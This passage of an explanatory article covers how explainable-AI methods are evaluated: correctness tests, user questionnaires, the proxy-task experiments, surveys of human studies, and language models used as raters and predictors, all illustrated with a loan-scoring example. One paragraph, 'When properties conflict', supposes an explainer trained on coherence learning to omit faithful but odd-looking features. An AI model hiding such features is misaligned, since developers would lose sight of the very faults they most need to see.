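Correctness is easiest to test on a model whose workings the researcher already knows. For example, a researcher can apply an explanation method to the loan table as if it were a black box and compare the result with the lender's rule. For models that nobody can read, researchers can design the training data so that only one rule works. Nauta and colleagues describe artificial images of flowers whose classes differed only in colour, so a correct explanation had to point to the coloured part. This assumes that the model learned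 the intended rule, which high accuracy supports but doesn't prove. Knowing the mechanism also doesn't settle which numbers are right. The loan rule justifies both 20 points for each fault (the Shapley values) and 30, 30 and 20 points (the effects of repairing each fault alone). Randomisation tests don't require a known mechanism, but passing one shows only that the explanation depends on the model.

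### Explainer and explainee

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, offer two questionnaires with similar wording. Experts who did not build the system complete the *goodness checklist*, which has seven yes-or-no items, such as whether the explanation has enough detail and whether it shows how reliable the system is. Users complete the *satisfaction scale* after working with the system, rating eight statements from 1 to 5. A credit specialist from another company could apply the checklist to the refusal letter, and applicants could fill in the scale.

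To develop the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting which draft items were essential, and dropped an item about irrelevant details, which many found confusing. Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones scored higher, but the difference fell short of statistical significance. The bad versions were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors, so the experiment is weak evidence that the scale can detect a polished but false explanation, since an applicant who believes the letter about the missed payment has no reason to rate it low.

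*Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) defines satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand, which limits what satisfaction ratings can measure. The paper therefore lists satisfaction alongside separate measures of understanding, curiosity, trust and performance. Researchers still use the satisfaction scale, for example in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025).

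Researchers can easily measure an explanation's length by counting its words, features or decision-tree steps. They can measure the effort it takes to read by timing readers or using a workload questionnaire such as NASA-TLX, which *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) lists as a common tool. Behaviour can be ambiguous, however, since an applicant who spends ten seconds on an explanation may have understood it at once or given up. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) lists eye movements as a measure of both curiosity and satisfaction, so a researcher needs other evidence to tell which a long look indicates.

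Researchers can measure the quality of explanations given in conversation by questioning the user or labeling the transcript. One questionnaire, the System Causability Scale, has ten statements on matters such as whether the explanation came in time and whether the user could adjust its level of detail. For the *Wired* dialogues, annotators labeled each turn. For a lender's chatbot, they could usefully label whether each reply answers the applicant's question.

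### Explainee and model

The tests of this relation ask people either to predict the model or to make decisions with its advice.

| Measure | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction test | Whether people can predict the model on cases like those tested | Whether they would make better decisions |
| Decision test | Whether explanations improve decisions in that setting | Whether people understand the model |
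| Trust rating | How far people say they trust the model | Whether their reliance on it is appropriate |

None of these establishes that an explanation is faithful. A decision test isn't necessarily application-grounded. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, 20 of which recruited novices.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether prediction tests and stated preferences could replace decision tests. A simulated AI assessed from photographs whether a meal's fat content exceeded a certain percentage. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them received both the AI's advice and its explanations.

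In the prediction task, 62 per cent of people preferred the AI that showed similar meals, while in the decision task 63 per cent preferred the one that listed ingredients. People predicted the AI's answers equally well with either explanation. But when the AI's advice was wrong, those who saw similar meals made the right decision 63 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those who saw ingredients. The prediction task therefore did not reveal an important difference between the explanations, and most people in the decision task preferred the one that led to more mistakes when the AI was wrong.

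Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can ignore it. In a follow-up, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. Asking loan officers to think aloud could therefore change the behaviour under study.

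Later experiments, including Chen and colleagues', have also found that ratings are a poor guide to how well explanations work. There is less evidence that prediction tests mislead, and it concerns people who make decisions with a model's advice. Shymanski (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, reports advice to measure the performance of human-AI teams directly, and concludes that the measure should fit the system's goal. Predicting the model is only a substitute for a loan officer's real task, but it is much closer to the real task of an applicant deciding whether to pay off a debt.

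### When properties conflict

Completeness often conflicts with brevity. An exact rule for the loan scores needs five numbers, including the extra 20 for low income with high debt. The linear surrogate with equal weights leaves out the extra 20 and so needs one number fewer, but it gets two decisions wrong, so here the lender should keep the longer rule. Thirty features would form 435 pairs, and an explainer would have to leave most of them out. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people were more satisfied with explanations they rated as complete and with those they rated as neither too simple nor too complex.

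Plausibility and faithfulness conflict when the model behaves strangely. Suppose a larger loan model penalises applications that people submit at night. "You applied at 2 a.m." would then be a faithful explanation, but most readers would think it absurd. It would score badly on a test of coherence and well on a deletion test. Nauta and colleagues point out that an unreasonable explanation can come from a fault in the model or in the explainer, and that you cannot tell which by inspecting the explanation. They also hope that developers will use quality measures as goals in training. If a developer chose coherence, the explainer could learn to leave out the time of day, even though the explanations that look wrong are the ones a developer most needs to see.

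### How many papers report human studies

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a database of academic papers. They found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts contained "XAI" or had words such as "explainable" or "interpretable" close to "AI" or "machine learning". They then kept only those in which "human", "user" or a similar word came just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". They read the remaining 253 papers and found that 16 were off topic and 128 of the other 237 included a human study, which is 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254.

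The figure is a minimum, because Suh and colleagues did not check the 18,001 papers that the second search removed. An abstract that mentions only "participants" or "a user study" would not match the search terms. Buçinca's abstract, which describes two online experiments and a think-aloud study, doesn't appear to match either. The search also excluded workshop papers and papers not in English. However, the total includes papers that may not need a human study, such as those that use explanations to make scientific discoveries.

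Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine out of ten human studies, the share would be only 7 per cent. But Nauta and colleagues, who read the papers instead of relying on keywords, found user studies in 22 per cent of them. Their sample is narrower, but it is a better guide to how often researchers at major conferences test new methods on people. Only 23 per cent of those user studies, or about one in twenty of all the papers, involved experts in the field. Some studies also prove little. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many only asked whether participants found the system explainable or preferred it to an obviously worse one.

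### AI models in place of people

Because human studies are slow and expensive, some researchers now ask language models to rate explanations. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 score explanations on eight qualities while playing a developer, a data scientist, a manager or a user without technical training. For comparison, 48 people rated six explanations of a prediction about whether a telephone customer would leave. The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69, which is encouraging but comes from a single case.

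The ratings of faithfulness are less convincing. They barely correlated with the results of a deletion test (−0.13). They correlated strongly with stability, partly because SHAP did better than LIME on both. The explanation method accounted for about 87 per cent of the variation in rated faithfulness. Since the prompt named the method, GPT-5.4 may have been rating the method's reputation. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings applies here too, because a rater who sees only the explanation cannot tell whether it matches the model.

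In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, a smaller Mistral model and people evaluate the same explanations of how a network classified iris flowers. They concluded that the language models could give useful subjective ratings but were not ready to replace human judges.

Language models can also replace people in prediction tests. *ConSim* (2025), a framework for running such tests on a large scale, presents them as a way to decide which human studies are worth running. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated and extended its experiments, in which a language model predicts how another model will classify a text. On several datasets, the predictor was right more than 70 per cent of the time without seeing any explanation or any example of the other model's behaviour.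 It seemed to classify the text itself and give its own answer as the prediction. Explanations improved the predictions little, and their content sometimes made no difference. One method described the concept "dentist" with words like "teeth" and "dentistry", and another with words like "professor" and "scholarship", but both led to the same average score.

The usual remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the predictor has to learn from the explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. A dummy explanation that only named the predicted class beat every real method, because it revealed what the labels stood for. In the loan example, an AI predictor choosing between "Outcome A" and "Outcome B" could score well after reading "this applicant is too risky", because it could work out which outcome is a refusal without learning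 anything about the lender's rule. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a dummy in every test, with more cases that the explained model gets wrong and several predictors.

AI predictors can underestimate explanations in this way, but they can also overestimate them. Hong and Roth found much larger gains for AI judges than for people. A lender could reasonably use a language model to find unclear sentences in a draft letter, but would still need to test the letter on readers.

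### Choosing measures for the loan model

The lender needs a different combination of measures for each purpose.

| Purpose | Check without people | Test with people |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging the model | Compare the explanation with the known rule | See whether developers find a planted fault |
| Advising the loan officer | Confirm that the explanation names the entries that decided the advice | Compare decisions with and without explanations |
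| Informing the applicant | Rerun the model for every change the letter mentions | Ask readers to predict the result of each repair |

To test explanations meant for debugging, a colleague could secretly change the rule so that the extra 20 points apply to low income with a missed payment instead of low income with high debt. The applicant's score would stay at 70, but the Shapley values would change from 20 each to 20 for income, 10 for debt and 30 for the missed payment. The lender can then measure how many developers find the fault and how long they take, with and without the Shapley values, which matters much more than whether they like the explanations.

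The officers should work on old files, including some with errors such as another person's debt. One group would see only the model's advice, and another would also see explanations. A third could see explanations written by an experienced colleague, a comparison that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend. The lender should record how often officers switch to the model's advice when it is right and resist it when it is wrong, and how long each file takes. Following Hullman and colleagues, it should judge each decision by the information in the file, not by whether the borrower later repaid.

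The lender can compare letters for the applicant by asking readers what would happen if they fixed each fault alone. The table shows how well a reader who believed each letter would answer.

| Letter | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| "We declined you because of your missed payment." | 0 of 3 |
| "Your risk is 70. Your income, your debt and your missed payment each added 20 points to it. Our limit is 42." | 1 of 3 |
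| "With a normal income or a modest debt we would have approved the loan. A clean payment record alone would not have been enough." | 3 of 3 |

Real readers may do worse, so the lender should test the third letter on people before sending it, and ask them how sure they are of each prediction. If readers understand two versions equally well, the lender could then use the satisfaction scale to help choose between them.
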